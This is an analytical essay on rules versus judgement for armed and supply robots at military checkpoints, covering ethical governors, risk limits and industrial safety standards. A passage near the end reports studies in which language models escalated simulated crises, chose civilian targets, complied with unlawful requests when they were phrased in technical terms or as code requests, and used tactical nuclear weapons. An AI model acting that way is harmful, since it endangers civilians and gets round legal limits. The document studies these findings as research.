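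## Choosing between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgement

An army that has worked out what its robots should do at the gate must still choose whether to make that answer a hard constraint or to explain its aims and leave each decision to the operator or the software.

A fixed rule lets everyone know beforehand what the robot will do. Engineers can test whether the robot obeys it, and a commander can post it at the checkpoint in the local language. After an incident, an investigator can establish whether the robot broke the rule without having to work out what the operator believed. The rule also stays the same after a bomb has killed a member of the platoon, or when someone makes a clever argument for an exception.

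Judgement is more useful than a fixed rule in situations the rule's author did not foresee. Under a literal non-harm rule, a robot would have to leave an unconscious man in a burning car if dragging him out might break his arm. Most people would see at once that the rule was not meant to prevent such a rescue.

Even an army that trusts judgement needs some fixed rules, because an enemy can jam the radio link to the person who was supposed to judge. Scharre (2018) points out in *Army of None* that armies will have to program in advance what a robot does when that happens. He also notes that predictability has a drawback, because people have exploited share-trading programs once they knew how the programs would react. A hostile crowd that knows what a robot will never do can plan around it in the same way.

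### A girl with a radio

Scharre was in a sniper team that climbed a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan at night to watch for Taliban fighters. At sunrise the soldiers found that they had little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of five or six with a couple of goats walked in a long circle around them, looking at them. They heard the chirp of a radio and realised later that she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave. Burt (2018), in *Book review*, dates the incident to 2004.

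Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do next time, and nobody suggested shooting the girl. They thought they might catch a civilian who came that close and search them for a radio, to find out whether fighters already knew the soldiers' position.

According to Scharre, shooting the girl would have been legal, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law of war sets no minimum age for losing protection. He may be right, but only while she was scouting. The soldiers also didn't understand what the radio meant until later, and before then the legal presumption that a person is a civilian would probably have protected her.

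Scharre adds that a machine programmed to comply with the law of war would have killed the girl. That does not follow, because the law permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not require them to. The robot would have killed her only if its programmers had told it to attack everyone it lawfully could. But his example shows that a robot whose only restraint is the law might do something the soldiers never even discussed.

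Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, describe a similar incident in Iraq, in which the Mahdi militia used a child as a spotter and American forces declined to shoot on moral grounds. They take the incident from the philosophers John Kaag and Whitley Kaufman, who argue that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. Kaag and Kaufman think that if it could, people would probably have discovered many of the rules long ago.

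A strict non-harm rule would rightly stop a robot on the mountain from shooting the girl, whatever she was carrying and even if the law allowed it. But it would also wrongly stop the rescue robot from harming a gunman who is trying to kill the wounded soldier it carries.

Each exception added to a fixed rule makes it harder to check and publish, and covers only cases somebody has already thought of. Suppose the rule allows the robot to shoot only at someone who is trying to kill a person at that moment. The robot could then stop a gunman. But if men holding a girl's family hostage put an explosive vest on her and send her towards the gate, the rule may also allow the robot to shoot her, and it gives the operator no reason to look for a better option, such as clearing the queue and talking to her from a distance. The rule's author could add a clause about children, and then another about children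 who are firing rifles.

Scharre's team used judgement to decide not to shoot, and also to come up with the plan to search people, which would have protected both the girl and the soldiers. A non-harm rule would allow such a plan if the search hurt nobody, but somebody would still have to think of it.

### How well soldiers judge

The decent conduct of one team is weak evidence of how an army behaves. Between August and October 2006, researchers led by Colonel Carl Castro, who headed the military psychiatry department at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, surveyed 1,320 American soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) explains that commanders had asked the researchers to study troops' ethics for the first time so that they could improve training. The table combines results that Human Rights First published with one from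 Arkin.

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it saves a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
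| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I faced ethical situations in which I did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Arkin's figure of about 10 percent who admitted mistreating noncombatants also comes from this survey. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives separate figures for the soldiers, of whom 13 percent had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 percent had hit or kicked someone. It also puts the share of soldiers who would report a killing at 44 percent (581 of 1,320) instead of 55 percent. The sources do not explain the difference. On either figure, a commander could not count on soldiers who saw a wrongful killing to report it.

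The attitudes are worse than the reported conduct. A soldier who did not agree that all noncombatants deserve respect may have had no opinion, or may have been thinking of the man he suspected of burying a bomb. Major General Gale Pollock, who presented the results, said in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that troops were not acting on such thoughts. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that she asked people to remember that the troops had been seeing their friends injured. That explains the answers on torture, but it also raises concern about judgement at the gate, where soldiers will sometimes have to decide soon after losing a friend. Because troops were reporting on themselves, the true rate of mistreatment may have been higher than reported.

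The last row of the table shows that nearly a third of these men and women had received ethics training and still faced situations it did not resolve. This is a problem for both sides, because defenders of judgement can argue that no rulebook covers such cases, and defenders of rules can reply that the soldiers could not resolve them by judgement either.

Soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues evaluated a training programme for a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers during a 15-month tour in Iraq. Officers taught the leaders under them, who taught their own subordinates, in small-group sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The sessions used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start discussions about treating civilians and reporting crimes. Before the training, 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily. About three months afterwards, 5.0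 percent of 421 soldiers from the same brigade said so. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 percent.

The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the fighting, since combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Soldiers who had just taken the course may also have learned which answers their officers wanted. But if even half of the improvement was real, an hour or so of discussion achieved a lot, and a fair comparison of robots with soldiers would use trained ones.

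### Whether a machine could do better

Arkin concludes from the 2006 survey that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training. He thinks an imperfect robot would be worth using if it behaved better than soldiers do, and he is convinced that robots eventually can. Robots feel no anger and have no need to protect themselves. He adds that they could have better sensors and use information from many sources faster, and that a robot in a mixed team might report crimes that soldiers keep quiet about.

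The survey supports only half of the inference, because it shows that soldiers misbehave and that anger is associated with it, but not how machines would behave in the same situations. Suppose that soldiers at a set of checkpoints wrongly injure 100 people, 60 out of anger and 40 by mistake. Robots that never get angry would prevent the 60, so Arkin would be right as long as they made fewer than two and a half times as many mistakes as the soldiers. Avoiding mistakes depends partly on telling combatants from noncombatants, which Arkin lists among the "daunting problems" that remain.

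One of Arkin's examples is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed almost 300 people. He attributes the disaster partly to "scenario fulfilment", where people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, a weakness that a robot need not have. Steele and Heinze instead attribute it to the ship's Aegis targeting computer misidentifying the airliner and the crew trusting the computer over other evidence. The US Navy's investigation supports Arkin's explanation, since it found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. But Steele and Heinze's warning about trusting computers is still fair for any army whose soldiers rely on software to identify targets.

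Emotion can also prevent killing. As an example of how hard it is to make people into fighters, Arkin cites the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 percent of the American soldiers he interviewed had fired at the enemy in an engagement in the Second World War. Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, mentions sharp criticism of Marshall's methods but thinks other evidence supports the finding that many soldiers resist killing. Something like that resistance probably protected the girl on the mountain, but a robot has no such resistance unless someone programs a substitute for it.

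Sharkey, a computer scientist, mainly objects that laws need interpretation. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless unless the computer can identify civilians. Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which doesn't explain how to recognise one. The rule of proportionality is no easier to program, because there is no agreed way to measure civilian deaths against military advantage. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Knowing that it would be wrong to shoot these people requires some understanding of what they are doing and why.

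Shay lists ten of the Army's rules for soldiers, including "Soldiers treat civilians humanely" and "Soldiers destroy no more than the mission requires". She observes that even people find such rules hard to apply, because they have to decide who counts as an enemy combatant and what counts as torture.

Some of Sharkey's doubts concerned the cameras and recognition software of his time, which struggled with moving faces and hooded jackets. Today's vision systems recognise far more, and a robot might well notice a radio in a girl's hand. But that would not settle whether anyone should shoot her, so Sharkey's objection about interpretation has weakened less than his objection about sensors.

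Sharkey and Arkin are closer on whether to add safety constraints to armed robots. Sharkey dislikes talk of a robot with a conscience, which he thinks could become a public relations device, but he accepts that constraints to reduce civilian casualties would have real value. He would also spend money on better ethical training and monitoring of troops, and the brigade study by Warner and colleagues gives that suggestion some support.

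Responsibility is another reason to prefer a fixed rule. Sharkey compares punishing a robot to threatening a washing machine, and Steele and Heinze worry that nobody may be answerable when an autonomous weapon does something that neither its designers nor its commanders could predict. A fixed rule makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because a named officer approved it and a court can ask that officer why. If the software judges each case, the officer can say that he never knew what it would do.

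### When any chance of harm forbids an act

A non-harm rule avoids the hardest part of Sharkey's objection because the robot does not have to distinguish civilians from other people, only detect people. Even Sharkey thought sensors might detect a human, or at least an animal. But the robot can never rule out that its next action will injure someone.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises a general problem for absolute prohibitions. In its example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, how sure does the rescuer have to be that the skier is guilty?

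Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers to such cases, and each causes trouble for a robot. If any chance of injury forbids an action, the robot cannot drive near people or even stay parked, since a child might climb on it and fall. The rule then forbids everything and gives no guidance. If an action is forbidden only when injury is certain, the rule hardly ever applies. The robot could drive fast into a crowd because everyone might jump clear.

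That leaves a chance constraint, with the limit somewhere in between. The robot may take an action *a* only if

*P(injury | a) ≤ ε*,

where ε is the highest acceptable probability that the action injures someone. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the robot could drive slowly past a queue, but it could not force its way through a crowd.

The difficulty is that permitted risks add up. If each encounter carries the full permitted risk and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one injury in *n* encounters is

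*1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ*.

| Encounters | Limit of 1 in 10,000 each | Limit of 1 in 1,000,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% |

A robot at a busy gate could have 20,000 encounters in a couple of months. Under the looser limit, it would obey its rule every time and still be more likely than not to injure someone, with an average of two people injured. To keep the chance of any injury over that period below 1 percent, the limit would have to be about 1 in 2 million per encounter.

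Huemer objects that a risk limit can permit each of two actions but forbid the pair. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a robot makes two supply runs, each with a risk of 0.8 in 10,000. Each run is within the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6 in 10,000. Whether the rule permits them therefore depends on whether the planner treats the day's work as one action or two. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it seems wrong to run a court system, because any system that convicts people will sometimes convict the innocent.

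Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that a moral constraint protects individual people, and that the crowd at the gate is not an additional person. If each of two people faces an acceptable risk, neither can complain that the other faces one too. So the risks to 20,000 different people do not have to add up to a violation of anyone's rights.

This answer works well for travellers who pass the robot once, but less well for the shopkeeper who passes it twice a day. In 300 working days he has 600 encounters, and at 1 in 10,000 each, his chance of injury is about 6 percent. By Aboodi and colleagues' own reasoning, he has a strong complaint, because they judge the risk to each person by its total. A limit consistent with their view would apply to each person's total risk over a period such as a year. If the shopkeeper's yearly risk had to stay below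 1 in 10,000, each encounter could carry a risk of only about 1 in 6 million. An army that accepted their argument would still expect two injuries among its 20,000 strangers, and would have good reason to reduce that number even if nobody's rights were at stake.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) offers a different defence, arguing that absolutists can answer their critics with ordinary expected utility theory, which weights outcomes by their probability. Some philosophers have suggested scoring actions on separate scales, so that no amount of convenience makes up for harm, and treating very small risks as zero. If it didn't ignore very small risks, a robot that put harm first would always choose the action with the slightly lower chance of injury and would probably never leave the depot.

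But Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities up. A contractor could split a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury into twenty smaller risks, one for each wheel, sensor and type of bystander, and report that each was negligible. An army that sets a limit therefore has to state that it applies to the combined risk from all the ways the robot could hurt someone.

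Another reply is to make the ban absolute only for intended harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. A robot could then be absolutely banned from aiming force at people, while a chance constraint limited accidents. Smith and Jackson doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions, which might be unconscious. Huemer thinks the defender can deal with this by banning only consciously intended harm. He considers it a more serious objection that someone may intend the harm but be unsure whether the victim is innocent, as with the skier.

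Neither objection has much force against a non-harm rule for robots. The rule protects everybody, so the robot does not need to estimate anyone's guilt. Nobody can observe a soldier's intentions, but an engineer can remove a robot's gun or make sure it has no command for striking a person. The absolute ban on deliberate harm then requires no probabilities, though the limit on accidents is still a matter of degree, as it is for a truck with a driver. Some cases fall between the two. A robot that pushes a man out of the road is aiming force at him even if the expected injury is only a bruise, so the army has to specify whether the rule forbids pushing.

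An army could also give each robot a monthly risk allowance and deduct from it after every encounter, which would stop permitted risks from adding up without limit. But after a week of risky encounters, a robot might have to stop moving on the 20th, and it would take more risks with people at the gate at the start of the month than at the end. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If the cameras cannot see people in dark coats at dusk, the same fault will endanger people every evening, and the allowance will not protect them until somebody discovers the fault.

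### Rules that a language model interprets

Sharkey assumed that a programmer would have to define "civilian" before a computer could use the word. Large language models, which learn from text, can apply ordinary words without being given definitions. A robot's designers can therefore write its rules in plain English and have a model check each planned action against them. Researchers at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a robot constitution.

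In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV, a collection of test questions about what robots should and should not do. They based the questions partly on hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. They also had models write constitutions from this material and amend rules that proved too crude. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers agreed with people's 84.3 percent of the time, more often than with no constitution or with human-written rules.

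The model and the people still disagreed on nearly one answer in six. A wrong answer on a test is not an injury, and the researchers chose difficult situations, but that rate is far higher than 1 in 10,000. The result does support Kaag and Kaufman in one respect, because the short rules that people wrote by hand did worse than rules amended in light of many cases.

A companion study from the same group used decisions that robots and computers make in 824 works of science fiction. When the researchers added instructions meant to make the model behave badly, its answers agreed with human values 23.3 percent of the time without a constitution and 92.3 percent with one. This supports the claim that a written rule helps a model resist persuasion, although the model can still answer wrongly after reading the rule. Neither study tested how an army's robot treats a crowd throwing stones. Accidents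 in homes and plots from novels are a poor substitute, because the people in danger are seldom the ones attacking the robot.

Research on language models in war has mostly concerned larger decisions:

- Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of invented countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict.
- Toby Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which models chose military targets. All three models he tested chose some civilian objects, which the law forbids.
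- John Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models requests that openly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, but requests that used technical language or asked for computer code were more likely to succeed.
- Kenneth Payne (2026) set three models against one another in nuclear crises, and in almost every game at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

These studies are a reason not to let a model decide when to use force in the hope that it learned the law from its training data, but they are weak evidence about how a model would perform at a checkpoint. A model playing a head of state receives a written briefing and faces a rival that may strike first. At the gate, it would have to interpret video of a man pulling at an antenna, with only the machine at risk. Developers have also replaced most of the models tested, so the results do not show how well the best models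 of late 2026 would do. Mavi and colleagues' study is the most relevant because it tested whether models would refuse unlawful requests. But those requests were openly unlawful, and the man in the coat is a hard case because nobody knows whether shooting him would be unlawful.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement, because rules do not anticipate every situation. It keeps a few hard constraints for cases where a mistake would be disastrous, such as requests for help making weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In those cases it accepts that a rule may occasionally give the wrong answer, because a rule is predictable and hard to argue away. Claude is supposed to hold to these constraints even if it cannot immediately answer an argument for breaking them.

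The document's hard constraints apply when the model knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, and the model uses judgement in less certain cases. Huemer criticises thresholds of this kind, although Anthropic attaches no number to this one. The constraints restrict only the model's own actions, so it can always satisfy all of them by refusing to act. For a robot, stopping is not always safe. It is usually harmless at walking pace, but a rescue robot that stops under fire leaves its patient in danger.

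The constitution states how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic wrote it for general-purpose models, not armed robots, and none of its hard constraints deals with force against one person or a crowd. It is an example of how a company that had to choose a design combined fixed rules with case-by-case judgement, but it gives no evidence that this design works for a robot at a gate.

### Combining a rule with judgement

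An army can also fix some answers and leave others open. To decide which, it can compare the harm from the rule's errors with the harm from errors of judgement. Imagine 1,000 tense encounters at the gate. In 5 of them, an innocent person will die unless the robot shoots an attacker. Under a non-harm rule, all 5 die. Judgement that saved 4 of them would still be worse than the rule if it led the robot to kill more than 4 harmless people in the other 995 encounters, an error rate of about 0.4 percent. The camera system from the earlier example gives false alarms at a rate of 1 percent, and a robot that fired at every false alarm would kill about 10 harmless people.

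When only the machine is in danger, however, a fixed rule against force can wrongly sacrifice a robot, while an error of judgement can kill someone. Judgement would have to be almost perfect to be worth allowing, so a ban on using force to save the machine is a good candidate for a fixed rule. The case for a fixed ban on retaliation is at least as strong, because the law already forbids nearly all retaliation and anger is most likely to distort judgement just after an attack.

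One mixed design therefore combines fixed rules with case-by-case judgement. The robot never retaliates and never uses force to save itself, but if a gunman is shooting at a patient or at people in the queue, the operator decides whether to use force. This design can handle both the girl and the wounded soldier, provided that the operator has good judgement. It can also be abused, because a soldier who wants to shoot the man at the antenna only has to say that he feared for someone's life. The fixed rules hold only if the army checks such claims against the robot's recordings.

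In another design, judgement may only add restraint. Written rules set the most force the robot may use, and the operator or the software can refuse to use it but can never authorise more. The ethical governor works roughly this way when it blocks a proposed shot. In the mountain case, the law might have permitted a shot at the girl, but anyone with a veto could have stopped it. This design also makes a language model's mistakes less dangerous, because the written rules still block an unlawful shot if someone tricks the model into approving it.

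Requiring both the operator and the software to approve a shot greatly reduces wrongful shootings, but it also lets more attackers through. Suppose the operator would wrongly approve a shot at 1 in 100 harmless people who look threatening, and the software at 1 in 50. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 1 in 5,000. But if the operator recognises 95 percent of real attackers and the software 90 percent, about one attacker in seven would get through. Soldiers at Ganjgal faced a similar problem when headquarters refused to support them.

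The mistakes may not be independent either. Steele and Heinze warn that a computer's advice gives people a "moral buffer", a feeling that the machine has made the decision. An operator who knows that the software will block a bad shot may look less carefully before he asks to fire. If he does, the rate of wrongful shootings moves back towards the software's 1 in 50. An army could reduce this effect by making the operator record his own decision before he sees the software's.

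The rules can also depend on who is in control. While the link to the operator works, he may use the robot's weapons to defend people. If the link fails, the robot falls back on the non-harm rule and can only stop, retreat or shield someone. This keeps people responsible for every shot and answers Scharre's question about what to write in the code. However, it gives insurgents a reason to jam the radio, since jamming disarms the robot. At a checkpoint, where the operator sits a few metres behind the barrier, the army can connect him to the robot by cable instead. That isn't possible for a rescue robot on a distant ridge, so jamming would leave its patient without armed defence.

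## Building the rule into the machine

To build "never injure anyone" into a robot, engineers have to express it as a calculation that a computer can repeat several times a second. They can treat harm in that calculation as a limit or as a penalty. The two approaches often lead to the same action on an ordinary day, but can lead to different actions when a mission is urgent.

### Limits and penalties

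In the earlier notation, a robot with a limit has this task:

*maximise B(a), subject to P(injury | a) ≤ ε*.

With a penalty, the task becomes:

*maximise B(a) − w × P(injury | a)*.

Suppose a supply robot meets a crowd on the road and can wait, edge past or push through. The limit is 1 in 10,000, and the penalty *w* for an injury that is certain to happen is 10,000 points. An ordinary delivery is worth 40 points if the robot edges past and 100 if it pushes through and arrives sooner. An urgent delivery is worth ten times as much.

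| Action | Chance of injury | Within the limit? | Score with penalty, ordinary delivery | Score with penalty, urgent delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Edge past | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | 39.5 | 399.5 |
| Push through | 1 in 100 | No | 0 | 900 |

Under both methods, the robot edges past when the delivery is ordinary. When the delivery is urgent, the robot with the penalty pushes through, although the people in the road are in just as much danger as before, while the robot with the limit still edges past.

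Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 points would stop the robot from pushing through, but it would also make the robot wait on ordinary days, when edging past would score 40 − 50 = −10. A penalty of 100,000 gives the right answer in both cases, until the value of a delivery rises another tenfold. The robot pushes through whenever the extra benefit is greater than the penalty *w* times the extra risk, so a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. A commander who marks every delivery as urgent could therefore cancel the protection without changing the safety code.

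If engineers know the largest reward the robot will ever face, they can set a penalty large enough to work like a veto. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, acknowledge that suitable weights can do this. Their software instead uses a strict order of priority. It keeps only the actions that are best for the humans, then picks from those whichever is best for the robot.

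Sometimes no penalty for harm, however large or small, makes a robot choose the best permitted action. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical example that could describe a dial that makes a robot bolder as it turns from 0 to 90 degrees. The delay is the cosine of the angle and the harm is its sine. If the harm may not exceed 0.5, the best setting is 30 degrees, where the delay is 0.87. A robot that minimises delay plus *c* times harm never chooses 30 degrees. It turns the dial to 90 degrees if *c* is below 1, doing twice the permitted harm, and to 0 if *c* is above 1, accepting the longest delay.

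Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes people more accountable, because relaxing it visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit negotiable goals, such as saving battery power.

A limit also needs a fallback, because sometimes every available action breaks it. If a child runs in front of a moving robot, braking and swerving may both carry a risk of harm above 1 in 10,000. So engineers have to add a second instruction, such as to choose the action with the lowest risk.

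### Inside the ethical governor

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the robot's weapons and the software that chooses its actions. His team's prototype works in seven steps.

1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor collects evidence. The robot's sensing software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. The governor combines this with maps and mission data to produce statements such as "target is near a cultural landmark".
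3. It checks the identification. If the certainty is below the mission's threshold, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
4. It checks the prohibitions, and a single match is enough for a veto. One of them forbids an attack if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.
5. It checks the obligations. At least one rule has to require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
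6. It calculates proportionality. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries each position from which the weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and selects the one that would cause the least death and damage. If that is still too much for a target of this importance, it tries a weaker weapon.
7. It either lets the attack go ahead or blocks it. After a veto, the robot continues its mission, and the operator learns which rule stopped the attack.

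The rules from the law of war sit in a permanent store, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a temporary store.

The fifth step would have protected Scharre's girl with the radio, unless the mission's orders required the robot to engage enemy scouts.

The prohibitions are hard constraints, but the proportionality step weighs civilian harm against military advantage, as the law's own rule of proportionality does. The prototype rates the military need to destroy a target from 1 to 5. At level 1, the governor permits no damage to civilians or their property. At level 5, it permits even high damage. Whoever rates the targets therefore partly controls how many civilians the robot may kill.

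Each constraint also has a switch that turns it on or off, partly so that an operator can override it. An army that wants an absolute rule would have to remove that rule's switch, or at least protect the switch with the two-key permission.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation. The robot was an uncrewed aeroplane with missiles and bombs, and its controller was programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In the first test, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the attack after finding a place to drop a bomb that would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings, but might kill the people in the taxi.

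These tests show that the software can apply its rules once it has an accurate description of the situation. The team assumed that robots would eventually identify targets reliably, and used invented figures for the effects of the weapons. It did not test the governor on a ground robot or in a crowd, and nobody attacked the aircraft or tried to deceive it. The cemetery test also depended on a map. The rule that blocked the attack concerned the place and would have blocked it even without a funeral, so the test does not answer Sharkey's worry about insurgents burying their dead.

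### The governor under each of the three rules

Engineers could adapt this design to any of the three rules at the checkpoint. They would need fewer parts of the governor for a stricter rule.

| Part of the governor | Never retaliate | Never use force to protect the machine | Never harm anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying enemies | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Added prohibition | Force against somebody whose attack is over, unless he is a lawful target for another reason | Force when only the robot is in danger, with the same exception | Any action too likely to injure a person |
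| Obligations to fire | Stay | Stay, except any that damage to the robot would trigger | Fall away |
| Proportionality | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Detecting people | To spare bystanders | To spare bystanders and find out who is in danger | For everything the robot does |

To follow a ban on retaliation, a robot's software has to record when an attack began and judge whether it has ended. That judgement is difficult when a boy who has thrown one stone bends down and may be picking up another. The software still has to recognise enemy fighters, because the ban does not protect them.

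The ban on protecting the machine is easier to add. Since the governor never permits an attack without an obligation, engineers only have to make sure that damage to the robot does not create an obligation. The stricter version, which also stops soldiers from using the robot as bait, would require software that does not treat an attack on the robot as evidence that the attacker is a lawful target. Under either version, the robot has to determine whether anyone else is in danger. A rescue robot could do this partly with a switch that shows whether a patient is on board.

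With a full non-harm rule, the governor only has to detect people, estimate the risk that an action would injure them, and block the action if that risk is too high.

The remaining task is still hard, partly because the governor has to handle doubt in the opposite way from Arkin's design, in which a robot that is unsure about a target holds its fire. Under a non-harm rule, a robot that can't tell whether a shape in the road is a person or a sack has to assume it is a person. If engineers set the detector to miss almost nobody, the robot will often stop for sacks.

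The check also has to cover much more than weapons. Arkin's governor examines lethal force, so a robot reversing over a man's foot would not trigger it. Under a non-harm rule, the software has to check every movement of the tracks and the gripping arm, and perhaps the siren, which could damage the hearing of anyone next to it. Blocking an action, which is enough to stop a shot, may not be enough to stop a vehicle. If the software cuts the power on a hill, the vehicle may roll into the people below, so the safe response is to brake.

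### Constraints on the whole mission

After a veto, Arkin's robot carries on with its mission or makes a new plan. A commander at a gate may want to decide beforehand what the robot does next. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School developed over about two decades, partly through sea trials with underwater robots.

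One design divides a robot's control into three levels, modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out single commands, such as a turn of the rudder. The middle level performs routine tasks, such as searching an area. The highest level corresponds to the ship's command and contains most of the ethical constraints.

A mission is a chart of goals. The robot can leave each goal by one of three routes, depending on whether it succeeds, fails beyond recovery, or detects that continuing would break a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues keep the third route separate from ordinary failure because the two often call for different next steps.

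One goal for a supply robot might be to drive to an outpost. If it arrives, it unloads. If a track breaks, it calls for recovery. If people block the road and are too close for it to continue safely, it stops and calls the operator. The next step on the chart might be to wait for the road to clear, but the Postgraduate School's method requires a time limit on any such loop, so the robot might turn back after half an hour. For an armed robot, a constraint can require it to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

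The method also records which constraints each robot can recognise. A planner could then see before the mission that a robot with no night camera should not carry supplies through a town after dark. An officer can read the chart without knowing how to program, and software can search it for routes that break a constraint.

The chart does not explain how a robot knows it is about to break a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues leave that to separate descriptions and assume the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough. They also assume the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The chart therefore supplements a governor, which can check each movement, by determining what the robot does once it has had to stop.

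### Measuring harm in ordinary robotics

Factories have had to define harm by robots in terms engineers can measure. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 10218-2, a revised safety standard for industrial robot systems (ISO, 2025). According to The Robot Report, the revision incorporated the requirements for robots that work beside people, previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

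One approach lets a robot touch people but restricts how hard. The 2025 standard limits both force and pressure, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains. The force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as a push from a padded arm, and the pressure limits for sharp edges. The standard also distinguishes between contact that clamps part of the body, as when a robot at the gate pins a man's leg against the barrier, and contact that leaves the person free to move away, as when a robot bumps him in the open road.

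Whether a robot can rely on this approach depends heavily on its weight. At 1 metre per second, a 45-kilogram patrol robot has about 23 joules of kinetic energy, while a one-tonne supply vehicle has 500. Padding and weak motors might make the patrol robot safe to bump into, but the supply vehicle will usually have to keep away from people.

An army cannot simply adopt the factory limits. The ISO standard excludes military and police robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. Its limits are meant for workplaces, and a ten-year-old at a checkpoint is smaller than a factory worker and has had no safety training. The data behind the limits may also change. Germany's standards institute lists an international project, begun in June 2025, on how much contact the human body can tolerate (DIN's *Collaborative Safety*).

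The other approach keeps the robot far enough away that it can always stop before it touches anyone. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for this protective distance:

*S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r*.

The first three terms are the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and its braking distance. *C* is a safety margin that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* bases on how far a person is expected to reach. The last two terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

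Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot drives towards him at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking. Leaving out the margins for now:

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes.
- Braking takes another 0.15 metres.

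The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is still 0.89 metres away. If he is running at 5 metres per second, the distance rises to 2.25 metres.

In a crowd at arm's length, about 0.7 metres, a robot at this speed must stop because people are already too close. Driving more slowly shortens the protective distance, but a person can still cover 0.16 metres during the 0.1 seconds the robot takes to react. With a reach margin of 0.7 metres, the protective distance is 0.86 metres even at the lowest possible speed, so the robot cannot move at all in such a crowd.

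That is safe for the crowd but leaves the robot stuck, and people who notice this can trap it on purpose. Engineers could reduce the problem by combining the two approaches. A light robot with covered tracks could drop the reach margin, creep forward and rely on the force limits if it touches someone. This would satisfy the army's rule only if the rule doesn't count a gentle push as harm.

The protective distance also covers only the robot's own movement. If a boy runs into a robot that has already stopped and breaks his nose, the robot has still met the requirement.

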